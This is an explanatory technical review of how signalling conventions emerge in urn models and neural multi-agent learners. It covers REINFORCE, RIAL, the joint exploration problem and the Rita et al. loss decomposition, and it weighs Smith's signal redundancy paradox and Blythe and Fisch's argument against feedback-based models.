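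2. If the sender has T balls in total, the average change in these shares per round is F(x)/(T + 1), where F depends only on the current shares. As the balls pile up, each round matters less and the randomness averages out, so the process comes to follow the smooth path given by dx/dt = F(x).
3. A quantity that can only rise along this path rules out cycles, so the process must approach a place where F is zero.
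4. There are only two kinds of such place. One is the pair of perfect codes. The other is the surface where Q = x_1a x_2b − x_1b x_2a equals zero. On this surface the sender's odds of choosing a over b are the same in both states, so the signals carry no information. Successes still add balls there, but on average they add each kind in proportion to its current share, which changes nothing.
5. The surface is unstable. Whenever Q is positive, the average movement increases it, and whenever Q is negative, the average movement makes it more negative. The probability that the process nevertheless settles on the surface is zero.

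In the table above, Q starts at 0, falls to −0.04 after round 1 and reaches −0.10 after round 4. The two perfect codes have Q = 0.25 and Q = −0.25, and by symmetry each emerges half the time. Spike and colleagues credit Beggs with a proof for this game. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) instead credits Argiento and colleagues, and cites Beggs for more general results about this kind of learning.

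The theorem describes the long run, which can take more than a million rounds to reach. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. Most runs ended with a success rate above 99.9 per cent, but three were still below 80 per cent.

### Larger games get stuck

Barrett also tried games with more states. The share of runs that failed to reach a perfect code was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. (He describes a failure as a success rate below 0.8, but the eight-state figure matches the share of runs below 0.875, which is the success rate of a code with just one ambiguity among eight states.) More time does not seem to help much, since 19 per cent of four-state runs were still failing after 100 million rounds.

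In the three-state game, every failed run ended in the same sort of partial pooling. In one run, the sender used either a or c in state 1, and b in both of the other states. The receiver responded to b with act 2 about 62 per cent of the time and act 3 the rest, so the pair succeeded two-thirds of the time. The sender could have distinguished all three states by keeping a for state 1 and using c for state 3. But the receiver's urn for c contained 146,829 balls for act 1 and only one for act 3, so trying c in state 3 would almost certainly fail. An unused signal would have had a better chance of success, because the receiver's urn for it would still have contained one ball for each act, but all three signals were already in use.

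Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that for any number of states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and eventually levels off, but the final code can contain both synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states). Any code has some chance of emerging if it uses every state and signal and no single link between a state and a signal belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck. With two states and two signals, only the perfect codes meet this condition.

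Agents are less likely to reach a perfect code when some states are more common than others. When one of three states occurred 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code. Sixty-three levelled off at a success rate of 0.9 and 37 at 0.8. A receiver that ignored the signals and always guessed the common state would also score 0.8, so the signals were of no use in those 37 runs. These runs cast doubt on Barrett's conjecture that urn learners always develop a more or less efficient language if they have enough signals, which he based on never having seen a success rate below one half.

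### Forgetting and punishment

Since the trouble comes from the balls that partial success has piled up, an obvious remedy is to take some away. Barrett tried removing balls of the kind drawn after each failure, always leaving at least one of each kind:

| Balls added after success | Balls removed after failure | Four states: successful runs | Eight states: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
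| 3 | 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |

Punishing failure makes agents less likely to use ambiguous signals, which fail repeatedly, while leaving reliable signals intact. But too much punishment stops the agents from learning anything. A receiver guessing among eight acts is wrong seven times out of eight. If each failure weakens the link between a signal and an act as much as a success strengthens it, a promising link can disappear before the agents can build on it. The best penalty therefore depends on the size of the game, which the agents would have no obvious way of knowing.

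Random forgetting worked even better. After every round, Barrett multiplied the number of balls of each kind in each urn by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. All 100 runs with three, four and eight states then approached perfect success. Adding noise to the sender's signals did not help, because the disturbance has to be proportional to the urn's contents, and a few odd signals make no difference to an urn with hundreds of thousands of balls.

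Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, also tested a learning rule that psychologists had fitted to human behaviour. Under this rule, old experience fades by 0.1 per cent at each step, and a payoff counts only to the extent that it exceeds a moving reference point based on past payoffs. A pair used to succeeding two-thirds of the time therefore gets less reinforcement from each success. With the settings estimated from people, 3.5 per cent of three-state runs failed, but none failed after one setting was changed to reduce a payoff's effect on the choices the agent had not made.

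A newer approach prevents the ambiguity. Shearer pointed out in 2025 that in the standard model, the sender consults only the urn for the current state, so nothing stops the urns for two states from filling up with the same signal. In his version, the sender has one urn for each signal, holding balls labelled with states, and tries the urns in a fixed order. It draws a ball from the urn for signal 1 and sends signal 1 if the ball matches the current state. If not, it tries the urn for signal 2, and so on, and stays silent if nothing matches. The receiver goes through its possible acts in the same way.

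If 90 per cent of the balls in the urn for signal 1 are for state 1, the sender can use signal 1 in state 2 at most 10 per cent of the time, which discourages bottlenecks. In state 1, it reaches signal 2 only 10 per cent of the time, which discourages synonyms. Shearer proved that these learners reach a perfect code with probability 1 for any number of states, however unequal their probabilities. In a simulation with five states, the rarest of which occurred 1.3 per cent of the time, 99.1 per cent of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent after ten million rounds. So reward alone can be enough in games of any size, though these agents, unlike Lewis's, have the option of doing nothing.

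### REINFORCE: reward for a neural sender

An urn model needs a separate urn for every state, so it can't cope with photographs, no two of which are the same. A neural sender instead computes a probability π(m|s) for each signal m from whatever it observes, s. The standard way to train it from reward is REINFORCE, which makes this change to the weights θ after each round:

θ ← θ + α(R − b) ∇ log π(m|s)

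R is the reward, b the baseline, and α the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(m|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen signal more likely. Let R(m) be the average reward that follows signal m. The expected reward is Σ π(m|s) R(m), and its gradient is Σ R(m) ∇π(m|s). Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, this equals the average of R ∇ log π over the signals the sender chooses. The sender can therefore estimate the gradient by trying signals and observing the rewards. The baseline reduces the noise in this estimate. It does not change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ ∇π = 0.

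For a sender that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the gradient of the chosen signal's log-probability with respect to the scores is e_m − π, where e_m is the one-hot vector for that signal. Suppose there are two signals with probability ½ each, the sender picks a, the baseline is ½ and the step size is 1. After a success, the scores change by ½ × (½, −½) = (0.25, −0.25), which raises the probability of a to 0.62. After a failure, the scores change by the opposite amount, which lowers it to 0.38. REINFORCE lowers the probability after a failure because of the baseline. With a baseline of 0, a failure would change nothing, as in the basic urn model and the 2026 model of Toquebiau and colleagues, whose sender learns only from successful rounds.

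The sender's update uses only the sender's own probabilities and a single number, the reward, with no information from inside the receiver. Backpropagating an error through the receiver would instead give the sender a separate value for each component of the signal.

### RIAL

Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which uses Q-learning instead of REINFORCE and passes no gradient between agents. Each agent's network produces Q-values for its possible messages as well as for its actions. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values, but 5 per cent of the time it picks at random to explore. Training then adjusts the values for the action and message it chose.

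From one agent's point of view, the other agents are part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn. Q-learning systems normally store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues had to turn this off because a partner's stored response to a message may no longer match how it responds now.

RIAL did worse than DIAL partly because a RIAL sender gets less feedback. It needs a separate output for every possible message but gets an error only for the one it sent. To choose among 16 messages, a RIAL agent needs 16 outputs. A DIAL agent needs four, one for each bit, and gets a gradient for all of them every time. RIAL does have an advantage when agents don't share weights, because they train under the same conditions in which they will later operate.

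### The joint exploration problem

The sender is rewarded for a useful message only if the receiver interprets it correctly. Early in training, the receiver usually doesn't, so the sender learns not to send that message again. The receiver also gains nothing by paying attention to messages as long as they are random.

The two-state game shows how this works. Let the sender choose signal a with probability ½ + ε in state 1 and ½ − ε in state 2, and let the receiver perform act 1 with probability ½ + δ on signal a and ½ − δ on signal b. The probability of success in either state is then

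(½ + ε)(½ + δ) + (½ − ε)(½ − δ) = ½ + 2εδ

Each agent's incentive to improve is proportional to how much the other has already learned. If the receiver ignores the signals, δ is zero and the sender's choice of ε makes no difference. The same is true of the receiver's choice of δ if the signals are uninformative and ε is zero. If δ is 0.01, the right signal succeeds 51 per cent of the time and the wrong one 49 per cent, so a sender would need about ten thousand trials to tell them apart with any confidence.

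This doesn't stop urn learners in the two-state game, since any small deviation from zero tends to grow. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why escape is harder in other tasks. Sometimes one act is best without communication. Suppose state 2 occurs 90 per cent of the time. A signal that raises the probability of state 1 from 10 to 40 per cent is quite informative, but act 2 is still more likely to be correct, so the receiver is right to ignore the signal. The sender therefore gets no reward for becoming more informative. Many training methods also give agents a bonus for varied behaviour, to keep them exploring, and this pushes the sender back towards random signals.

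Eccles and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to each agent's loss. The sender's term encourages positive signalling, which means sending different messages in different situations. One measure of this is the mutual information between the message and what the sender has observed:

I = H(m) − H(m|x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high if the sender uses all its messages about equally often, and the second is low if its choice of message is predictable from its observations x. Maximising I directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues kept the first term and pulled the second towards a target of about half its maximum. With 20 possible messages, meeting that target is like choosing evenly among four or five of them in each situation.

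The receiver's term encourages positive listening, or acting differently when the messages differ. The receiver's network learns to predict its own actions with the messages blanked out, and training rewards it when its actions with the messages present differ from this prediction. Neither term favours a useful code. A sender could maximise its term by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to random messages are harmful. The two terms only get the agents to start using the channel, so that the reward can then shape how they use it.

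In the first experiment, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 messages. The receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Both trained separately with REINFORCE. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, while the other could reach it but would have had to search for it. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents did better than was possible, or had been observed, without communication:

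| Added terms | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could have gained by making the best use of the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. With the listening term, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed. With the signalling term, the receiver's rose first. This is good evidence for their explanation that each term gives the *other* agent a reason to learn. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an idea from earlier work, never got communication started in the digit task. The sending policy that most influences a given receiver need not depend on what the sender has seen.

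Treasure Hunt also shows the limits of the method. In the run with the median score, the sender went to the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. When the researchers replaced the sender's messages with the symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached it in 36 steps on average instead of 101, so it understood the symbol. Like Barrett's urn learners, the agents had found a code that helped and then stopped improving it.

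### Ambiguity and mismatch

Two agents can fail to communicate because the sender's messages are ambiguous or because the receiver misreads clear messages. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022) showed that the loss in a signalling game is the sum of two terms, one for each of these problems. In their main version of the game, the receiver has to reconstruct the object x that the sender saw, and the loss is −log ρ(x|m), where ρ(x|m) is the probability the receiver assigns to x after message m.

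Let ρ*(x|m) be the probability that an ideal receiver would give, one that knew exactly how the sender chooses its messages and applied Bayes' rule. Then

−log ρ(x|m) = −log ρ*(x|m) + log [ρ*(x|m) / ρ(x|m)]

Averaged over objects and messages, the first term is H(X|M), the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. Rita and colleagues call this the information loss. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here between the ideal receiver and the actual one. This is the co-adaptation loss. With two equally likely objects, it works out like this:

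| Sender | Receiver's probability for the right object | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different signal for each | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| A different signal for each | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The same signal for both | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The receiver can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, while the sender's behaviour affects both losses. Rita and colleagues show that a similar decomposition holds for other games and rewards, including a plain reward for a correct answer. In their experiments, though, only the sender learned from reward, using a policy gradient method like REINFORCE. The receiver learned by supervised training, which gave it the right object every time.

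The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million combinations, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell to about zero, even for objects the agents had never encountered. The co-adaptation loss also fell for the training objects, but rose for new ones. The agents were overfitting. The sender had found an unambiguous way to describe every object, but the receiver had learned to understand those descriptions only for the training objects.

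When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation loss from the sender's training, so that the sender learned only to be unambiguous, accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 percentage points. Adapting to a receiver evidently helps the sender develop a code that is easier to learn, as long as the receiver hasn't memorised the examples.

So they targeted the memorising instead. After every update to the sender, they replaced the receiver with a new one and trained it only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. They then tested each sender's code by training another new receiver on it. Accuracy on new objects rose from 58 to 95 per cent. Topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ, rose from 0.22 to 0.39, which suggests a more systematic code. Constantly replacing the receiver takes a lot of computation.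 A combination that needs less, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and removing a normalisation layer from the receiver, reached 87 per cent accuracy. Similar changes to the sender did not help nearly as much.

The method also worked with photographs, where the receiver had to pick out the right image. When the agents trained on a hundredth of the available pictures, the method raised accuracy from 39 to 69 per cent on a set of celebrity faces and from 51 to 64 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. But the codes that generalised better on photographs did not have higher topographic similarity.

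## What is the signal redundancy problem?

Rita and colleagues gave their receiver the right object after every message. This is a sensible way to train a network, but it raises the question of what the message is for if the receiver can already get the right object without it.

Andrew D. M. Smith raised this question about simulations of language evolution in *Evolving Communication through the Inference of Meaning* (2003), calling it the signal redundancy paradox. He did not use this paradox to object to feedback. That extension came much later and is less secure than his original argument.

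### Signals that arrive with their meanings

In the simulations that Smith criticised, the learner receives a signal and its meaning together. Simon Kirby, one of Smith's supervisors, described the utterances in one such model as "pairs of strings of letters and meaning representations". Smith gives the example of a speaker who utters the string "zknvrt" while the meaning THREE APPLES passes directly into the hearer's mind. The hearer easily learns to associate the two, but it would have understood the speaker just as well without the string.

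Freeborn's measure of information gives the same result. This hearer is certain of the meaning with or without the signal, so the signal carries log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0 bits.

Smith presents signal redundancy as a dilemma. If meanings are transferable, the signals are redundant and the modeller might as well remove them. But a model without signals no longer resembles human language, which it was meant to explain. In *Stable communication through dynamic language* (2005), Smith asked why anyone would spend time and energy learning signals that provide no new information.

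In information theory, "redundancy" instead means repetition within a message. *Toward a Calculus of Redundancy* (2017) points out that engineers need this repetition to correct errors. Grammar is redundant in this sense too. *Meaning Redundancy*, from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, describes how languages often convey the same information at several levels, which helps the message get through. In "three apples", for example, both the number and the -s show that there is more than one apple. Smith's complaint, by contrast, is that the whole signal is unnecessary because the hearer gets the meaning another way.

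Putting a world into the model doesn't necessarily help. Smith discusses an early neural network model of shared vocabulary by Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst (1995). Its agents look at scenes and learn signals for them, but the scenes themselves serve as the meanings, and every agent can tell which scene a signal is about. Another model, by Henry Brighton, includes an environment, but the agents never interact with it. The experimenter assigns meanings to situations in advance, and the assignments are the same for every agent.

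### A public world and private meanings

Smith's way out is to deny that meanings can pass from one mind to another. His own model has three levels:

- a world of objects, which every agent can observe
- meanings, which each agent builds from its own experience and no other agent can see
- signals, which pass between agents

The links between the levels are also private, so an agent cannot look up which meaning another agent gives to an object or which signal the other agent uses for a meaning.

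An exchange then goes like this:

1. Both agents see the same small group of objects, called the context. The program picks one of them as the topic and identifies it only to the sender.
2. The sender looks for a meaning that fits the topic and none of the other objects in the context.
3. The sender utters a signal for that meaning, making up a random string if it has nothing suitable.
4. The receiver gets the signal and the context, and has to infer the meaning from these and from its earlier experience of the signal.
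5. Neither agent finds out whether the receiver was right.

Each object has features with values between 0 and 1, and a meaning is a range of values on one feature. When an agent cannot distinguish the topic from the other objects, it splits one of its ranges in half. Different agents split different ranges, so they end up with different meanings.

A sender and receiver can communicate even if they attach different meanings to a signal. Suppose the topic has a value of 0.8 on some feature and the other two objects have 0.2 and 0.4. The sender might take the signal to mean 0.5 to 1 and the receiver 0.75 to 1, but both ranges pick out the same object. Smith counts this as success. He argues that requiring identical meanings would involve looking inside the agents' heads, which people can't do with each other. If you ask a foreigner for a "jardal", you can only check whether they hand you what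 you wanted.

The context has to contain more than one object. With only one, the receiver would know the topic before it heard anything, and the signal would be redundant again. In *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, Blythe and Fisch (2025) found a similar effect in simulations where the receiver always knew the topic in advance. Some of the available signals could go unused because nothing depended on telling the meanings apart.

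Redundancy comes in degrees. In a world of 20 equally likely objects, identifying one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. If the agents' shared context narrows the choice to four objects, it supplies log₂(20 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.32 bits, and the signal has to supply the other 2. Smith thinks an ability to read other people's intentions is compatible with his model if it only narrows the possible meanings, but if it reveals the intended meaning completely, the paradox returns.

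### From transferred meanings to feedback

Blythe and Fisch turned Smith's paradox into an argument against feedback. They write that many models of how conventions form, including CommNet, rely on feedback such as pointing to confirm that the receiver understood. But confirming this requires conveying what the sender meant or how the receiver interpreted the signal. If the agents can already do that, the new signal is redundant.

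Suppose someone says "hungry" to a person who doesn't know the word, and rubs their stomach to show what they mean. If the listener understands the gesture, it already conveys hunger, and the word is redundant. Otherwise, the gesture cannot confirm anything about the word.

Blythe and Fisch also apply the argument to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. According to *Protolanguage reconstructed* (Smith, 2008), vervets have three calls, each for a different predator. Blythe and Fisch argue that the paradox applies even when researchers describe only what the caller does and how the other monkeys react, which leaves no meaning to confirm. Their reason is that predation informs the receiver of a failure at least as forcefully as pointing does.

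Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. When a sender first uses a new signal, the receiver does not know what it means.
2. To learn the signal from feedback, the agents have to find out whether the receiver understood it as the sender intended.
3. They can find this out only if one of them can convey what it meant or what it understood.
4. The new signal cannot do this yet, so they must have some other way to convey the same meaning.
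5. Therefore, agents that learn a signal from feedback could already communicate its meaning before they had the signal.

Readers can easily draw two different claims from this conclusion. The first is that the signal is useless even after the agents have learned it, because they could convey its meaning without it. The second is that a model that relies on feedback cannot explain how communication began, because its agents could communicate from the start.

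Blythe and Fisch claim both that the new signal is a redundant duplicate and that feedback-based theories cannot explain how communication develops from non-communicative behaviour. The second claim doesn't depend on the first. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, had already complained that most models build communication in from the outset, and someone who thought the new signals were extremely useful could make the same complaint.

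### Can a duplicate be useful?

The claim about usefulness is a sound objection to the simulations Smith had in mind. In those simulations, any meaning, however abstract, passes between agents instantly, perfectly and without using any resources, so a signal cannot improve on the transfer.

A word can be worth learning even when a gesture already exists for its meaning. Pointing works only for things that both people can see. Rubbing your stomach to show hunger takes a free hand and someone who is looking at you, and it can't easily convey that your brother was hungry yesterday. The word "hungry" works in the dark and can be part of a longer sentence. Even if a gesture and a word conveyed the same thing, the word might take less effort. Suppose the gesture takes 5 units of effort each time, the word takes 1, and learning the word takes 40. The effort saved then equals the effort of learning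 after 40 ÷ (5 − 1) = 10 uses.

A second signal also helps if the first is unreliable, which is redundancy in the engineering sense. If a gesture gets through 80 per cent of the time, and a word independently does the same, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent.

Feedback also arrives later, after the receiver has responded, whereas in Smith's target simulations the meaning arrives with the signal. This difference in timing makes the vervet example a poor one for the claim about usefulness. An eagle's attack reveals that there was an eagle, but too late for the monkey to hide. A monkey that understands the alarm call gets the same information while it can still act on it.

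The same goes for anything that people learn with help and later use without it. A teacher can spend a week pointing at tools and naming them, then ask for a hammer from the next room. The pointing conveyed everything the word "hammer" conveys, but only while the hammer was in view. A signal is redundant only if the receiver has the other source of information whenever it has to act. The five steps establish much less than that.

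This doesn't affect the claim about origins. A model with feedback may describe very well how a community can use its existing gestures to establish words, but it still starts with people who understand each other's gestures.

### Does feedback have to be communication?

The claim about origins depends mainly on step 3, that the agents can check their understanding only if one of them can convey a meaning to the other. Blythe and Fisch make the stronger claim that feedback presupposes an existing convention for the meaning. That seems too strong, because a traveller who doesn't speak the local language can point at a loaf of bread and the baker will understand, even though they share no convention for bread.

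*How to Bootstrap a Human Communication System* argues that motivated signs, which resemble what they mean or have some natural association with it, are important for starting communication. In an experiment, people had to communicate a set of items to a partner without using their language, through gestures alone, non-linguistic sounds alone, or both. Gesture was more effective than sound. People can therefore convey a good deal before agreeing on any code, and could use motivated signs to give feedback on a new signal.

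This removes the circularity of every convention needing an earlier one. But the participants were humans who already knew what communicating was and that their partners were trying to do it. Blythe and Scott-Phillips call the ability to show that one is communicating "signalling signalhood", and suspect that only humans have it. A model that starts with such people can explain where a particular code came from, but it assumes the ability to communicate.

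A more serious problem for step 3 is that agents can sometimes learn whether they succeeded without anyone conveying anything. In Lewis's game, both agents get a payoff if the receiver's act fits the state, and nobody has to report what the signal meant. If Paul Revere had misread the lanterns and prepared for the wrong route, he would have found out when the British arrived by the other one, even though the soldiers would not have been communicating with him.

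Blythe and Fisch's argument covers predation only if "communicate" applies to any event that carries information about success or failure. In that sense, a child who touches a hot stove has received a communication from it. Feedback would then always involve communication, but this would no longer be much of an objection. The claim about origins was that these models assume an ability to exchange meanings, and an animal can be attacked by an eagle without that ability.

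A further difficulty with the vervets is that their calls are largely innate, so natural selection plays most of the role that learning plays in the other models. A monkey that misreads a call and dies cannot learn from the mistake. Monkeys that respond appropriately leave more offspring, so no individual has to learn what a call means.

Feedback also doesn't have to reveal what a signal meant. An attack shows that something went wrong, and perhaps which predator was there, but a missing payoff in a game with many states shows only that the act was wrong. When Blythe and Fisch add feedback to their model for comparison, the receiver learns only whether its interpretation matched the topic. It strengthens the association if it did and weakens it if it didn't. Agents could get this much information from the results of their actions, as long as misunderstandings affect those results.

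Communication often has no visible result that would reveal a misunderstanding. If one person says a word for "cow" and another thinks of a horse, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone points, asks, or objects, which means the agents need another way to communicate. The redundancy argument is strongest for words that people use to draw attention to things or describe them, and much weaker for signals that guide an action whose success both agents will notice.

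### How much correction do children get?

Smith left feedback out of his model for a different reason. He thought any account of how people learn words should also cover children who get little or no correction, and he reviewed the evidence available in 2003.

In a study of American families in 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents did not correct their children's ungrammatical sentences but did correct untrue ones. Elena Lieven described cultures in which parents do not speak to children in the earliest stages of language learning, let alone correct them. Paul Bloom discussed children who developed language normally even though they could not speak and so had no speech to correct. Smith concluded that correction is neither frequent nor universal, whereas children everywhere learn words quickly.

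The evidence is less one-sided for words than for grammar. A child who calls a cat a dog has said something untrue, and the parents in Brown and Hanlon's study corrected untrue statements, which would help children learn what words mean. Children who cannot speak can still get some feedback, such as a parent's reaction when they fetch the wrong cup.

Other kinds of help also make a difference. Smith cites work by Michael Tomasello and colleagues showing that children had larger vocabularies if they and their parents often attended to the same thing, and that children learned words better when adults named whatever the child was already looking at. In some societies, adults rarely name things for children. According to research by Penelope Brown, Tzeltal-speaking adults in Mexico do not treat children as people to talk to until the children can walk properly. Smith says that children who grow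 up like this learn words much more slowly, but do learn them.

These findings are good evidence that people can learn an existing language without much correction. They are less relevant to how the first conventions arose, because the adults around these children already share a language and use it consistently. A child who misunderstands a word will hear it used correctly in other situations, but before any convention exists, there is no correct usage to observe. Blythe and Fisch object to relying on feedback when a communication system has to start from nothing. They do not deny that it plays a role in everyday conversation or in learning a language.

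## Does the problem apply to neural agents?

Neural agents start without a common code, but training can still teach them a great deal about each other. Whether the signal redundancy problem applies to them depends on how much their feedback reveals, which is easy to calculate for simple games.

### How much feedback reveals

Suppose there are M equally likely topics, and the receiver guesses blindly because it hasn't learned what any signal means. It needs log₂ M bits to identify the topic. A reward of 1 or 0 shows it only whether its guess was right, which happens with probability 1/M. On average, the reward therefore carries this many bits about the topic:

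H(1/M) = (1/M) log₂ M + (1 − 1/M) log₂(M ÷ (M − 1))

With ten topics, one guess in ten is right. The reward for a right guess identifies the topic, which gives 3.32 bits of information. A wrong guess rules out only one topic, which gives log₂(10 ÷ 9) = 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per guess.

| Topics | Bits needed to identify the topic | Bits from a reward of 1 or 0 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
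| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 58% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.08 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Corrective feedback always gives the receiver the full log₂ M bits, because it identifies the topic in every round. With two topics, that is no more information than a reward gives, but with a thousand it is nearly 900 times as much.

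Some well-known experiments are at the top of this table. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe one of the first studies of language emergence in deep networks, in which the receiver chose between two photographs and success was the only training signal. With only two photographs, a reward identifies the topic as well as pointing would. Toquebiau and colleagues disclose the topic to the receiver after every failure, but one of their four datasets has only two objects per scene, so the disclosure adds no information there. In two of the others, which have ten images per scene, a receiver that guesses blindly gets 0.47 bits from the reward and, on average, another 2.85 bits from the disclosure.

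These figures are for the start of training. Once the signals help the receiver choose correctly with probability q, the reward adds H(q) bits to what the signal already conveyed. This amount rises to 1 bit when the receiver is right half the time and falls to zero when it is always right. With a perfect code, the reward is redundant, which is the reverse of the situation Smith described.

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, while a backpropagated gradient can carry more. The sender already knows the topic but not how the receiver will interpret a signal. Unlike the reward, the gradient shows how the receiver's response would change if the signal were slightly different.

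In the earlier example of a receiver with three possible answers, the rows of the receiver's weights were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At the starting signal, (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0) if the first answer is right, (0, −1) if the second is right, and (1, 1) if the third is right. These are the rows of the weights with their signs reversed. Three rounds at that signal, one on each topic, therefore give the sender the receiver's entire code book, even though the receiver is still guessing blindly.

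The same is true of any receiver of this simple kind. The gradient is an average of all the rows, weighted by the receiver's current probabilities, minus the row for the right answer. Subtracting the gradients for two different right answers at the same signal cancels the average and leaves the difference between two rows. The receiver's choices depend only on these differences. With a deeper network, the gradient describes the receiver's behaviour only for signals close to the current one. The training program uses the gradient to adjust the sender's weights, and the sender's network does not decode any of this information.

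When agents are trained with rewards instead of correct answers, the gradient still contains the receiver's weights, scaled by how far the reward was above or below the baseline. So the sender can still get this kind of access to the receiver even if the outside world provides only rewards.

### What learners need from feedback

More information does not automatically lead to a better code. In *Learning, Feedback and Information in Self-Organizing Communication Systems*, Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2013) rebuilt four kinds of model in a common framework to find what each needs. Each agent's memory consisted of stored signal-meaning pairs, which worked like the balls in the urn model. Every population had ten agents, five signals and five equally likely meanings, and the researchers ran each configuration 10,000 times.

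| What the receiver finds out | Result without further help | What made perfect codes certain or nearly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was right | Few runs reached even 95% accuracy | Deleting a pair after a failure, or a limited memory |
| The topic, after a failure | No signalling system developed | Deleting a rival pair that gives the same signal another meaning |
| The topic, along with the signal | Perfect codes did not develop | Deleting a rival pair that gives the same signal another meaning |
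| The topic, along with the signal, when senders choose the signal likeliest to be understood | Perfect codes were not reliable | A limited memory, or new agents replacing old ones |

In the 2016 follow-up, Spike and colleagues found that none of 10,000 populations reached a perfect code from reward alone within 20,000 interactions. A memory limit of 35 pairs solved the problem, though a limit much below 25 was too small for a stable code. Every population reached a perfect code when only the receiver deleted a pair after a failure, but a few did not when the sender did so too.

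The models in the second and third rows of the table turned out to be almost the same. When only receivers learned, populations with corrective feedback took just as long to converge as populations in which the meaning arrived with the signal, while those with reward and punishment took much longer. Spike and colleagues explain that in both of the faster models, the receiver finds out what the sender meant whether or not communication succeeds. This is a problem for corrective feedback, because Smith objected to transferring the meaning alongside the signal, and pointing supplies the same information a moment later.

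From these comparisons, Spike and colleagues derived three requirements for learned signalling:

- Information about what signals refer to has to reach the receiver, at least some of the time.
- Something has to favour unambiguous signals over ambiguous ones.
- The agents, or the population as a whole, have to lose old information.

The last requirement, forgetting, matters because early experience comes from a time when everyone was using signals at random. Agents that never forget it learn more slowly later and can get trapped in an ambiguous code. But forgetting isn't always necessary. In the two-state game, two urn learners always reach a perfect code even though they never discard a ball. It is safer to say only that populations needed forgetting in these larger games.

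Ordinary training gives neural networks some help with the second and third requirements. When a receiver learns from the loss −log p, each update makes the right topic more likely for that signal and every other topic less likely, so the possible meanings of a signal compete. If the step size stays constant, new updates gradually overwrite the effects of old ones, whereas each new ball in an urn counts for less than the one before. The first requirement is therefore the one most in dispute, although these effects do not guarantee a good code.

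In reward models, the environment provides the information about reference. In models with corrective feedback, the agents have to provide it themselves, presumably by another means of communication, such as pointing. Spike and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needs environmental cues "to create reference where none existed before", while the other models assume some form of reference. The redundancy objection is therefore much stronger against feedback by pointing than against feedback by reward.

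Their simulations are also relevant to gradients. In some models, the receiver points at its guess so that the sender can see how it interpreted the signal. In the simulations, this pointing turned out to be unnecessary unless only the senders were learning. The important information passed from sender to receiver. A gradient between agents passes information from receiver to sender, as pointing does, but far more of it.

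### The charge against CommNet

Blythe and Fisch list CommNet among the models that rely on feedback "such as pointing", alongside three works on the evolution of language and communication, including Spike and colleagues' 2016 comparison. At the end of their paper, they cite CommNet again for "the traditional assumption of an explicit reward system". These descriptions differ, and only the second fits CommNet.

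In one game, five agents from a pool of 500 have to pull five different levers. When the agents learn from reward, nobody points at anything or states what a message means. The environment counts how many different levers were pulled and rewards the whole team accordingly. If the agents pull at random, the count provides about 1.56 bits of information, all of it about the levers. The messages have to convey which agents are present, and the count contains no information about that. Any one agent has about 2.6 billion possible sets of four partners.

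The supervised version of the game is more vulnerable to the problem. The right answers revealed each agent's rank among the five, which it was supposed to work out from the messages, so they amounted to corrective feedback. But the agents did nearly as well when they learned from reward, so they didn't depend on these answers.

In another of CommNet's tasks, it is hard to identify any meaning that the feedback could confirm. A team of five agents fights five enemy bots on a grid. At the end of the game, the team gets a penalty of 1 if it lost or drew, plus a smaller penalty for the enemy's remaining health. This reward gives very little information about whether any particular message was understood. With the plain network module, CommNet won 44.5 per cent of the time and independent agents won 34.2 per cent, though CommNet's results varied a lot between runs.

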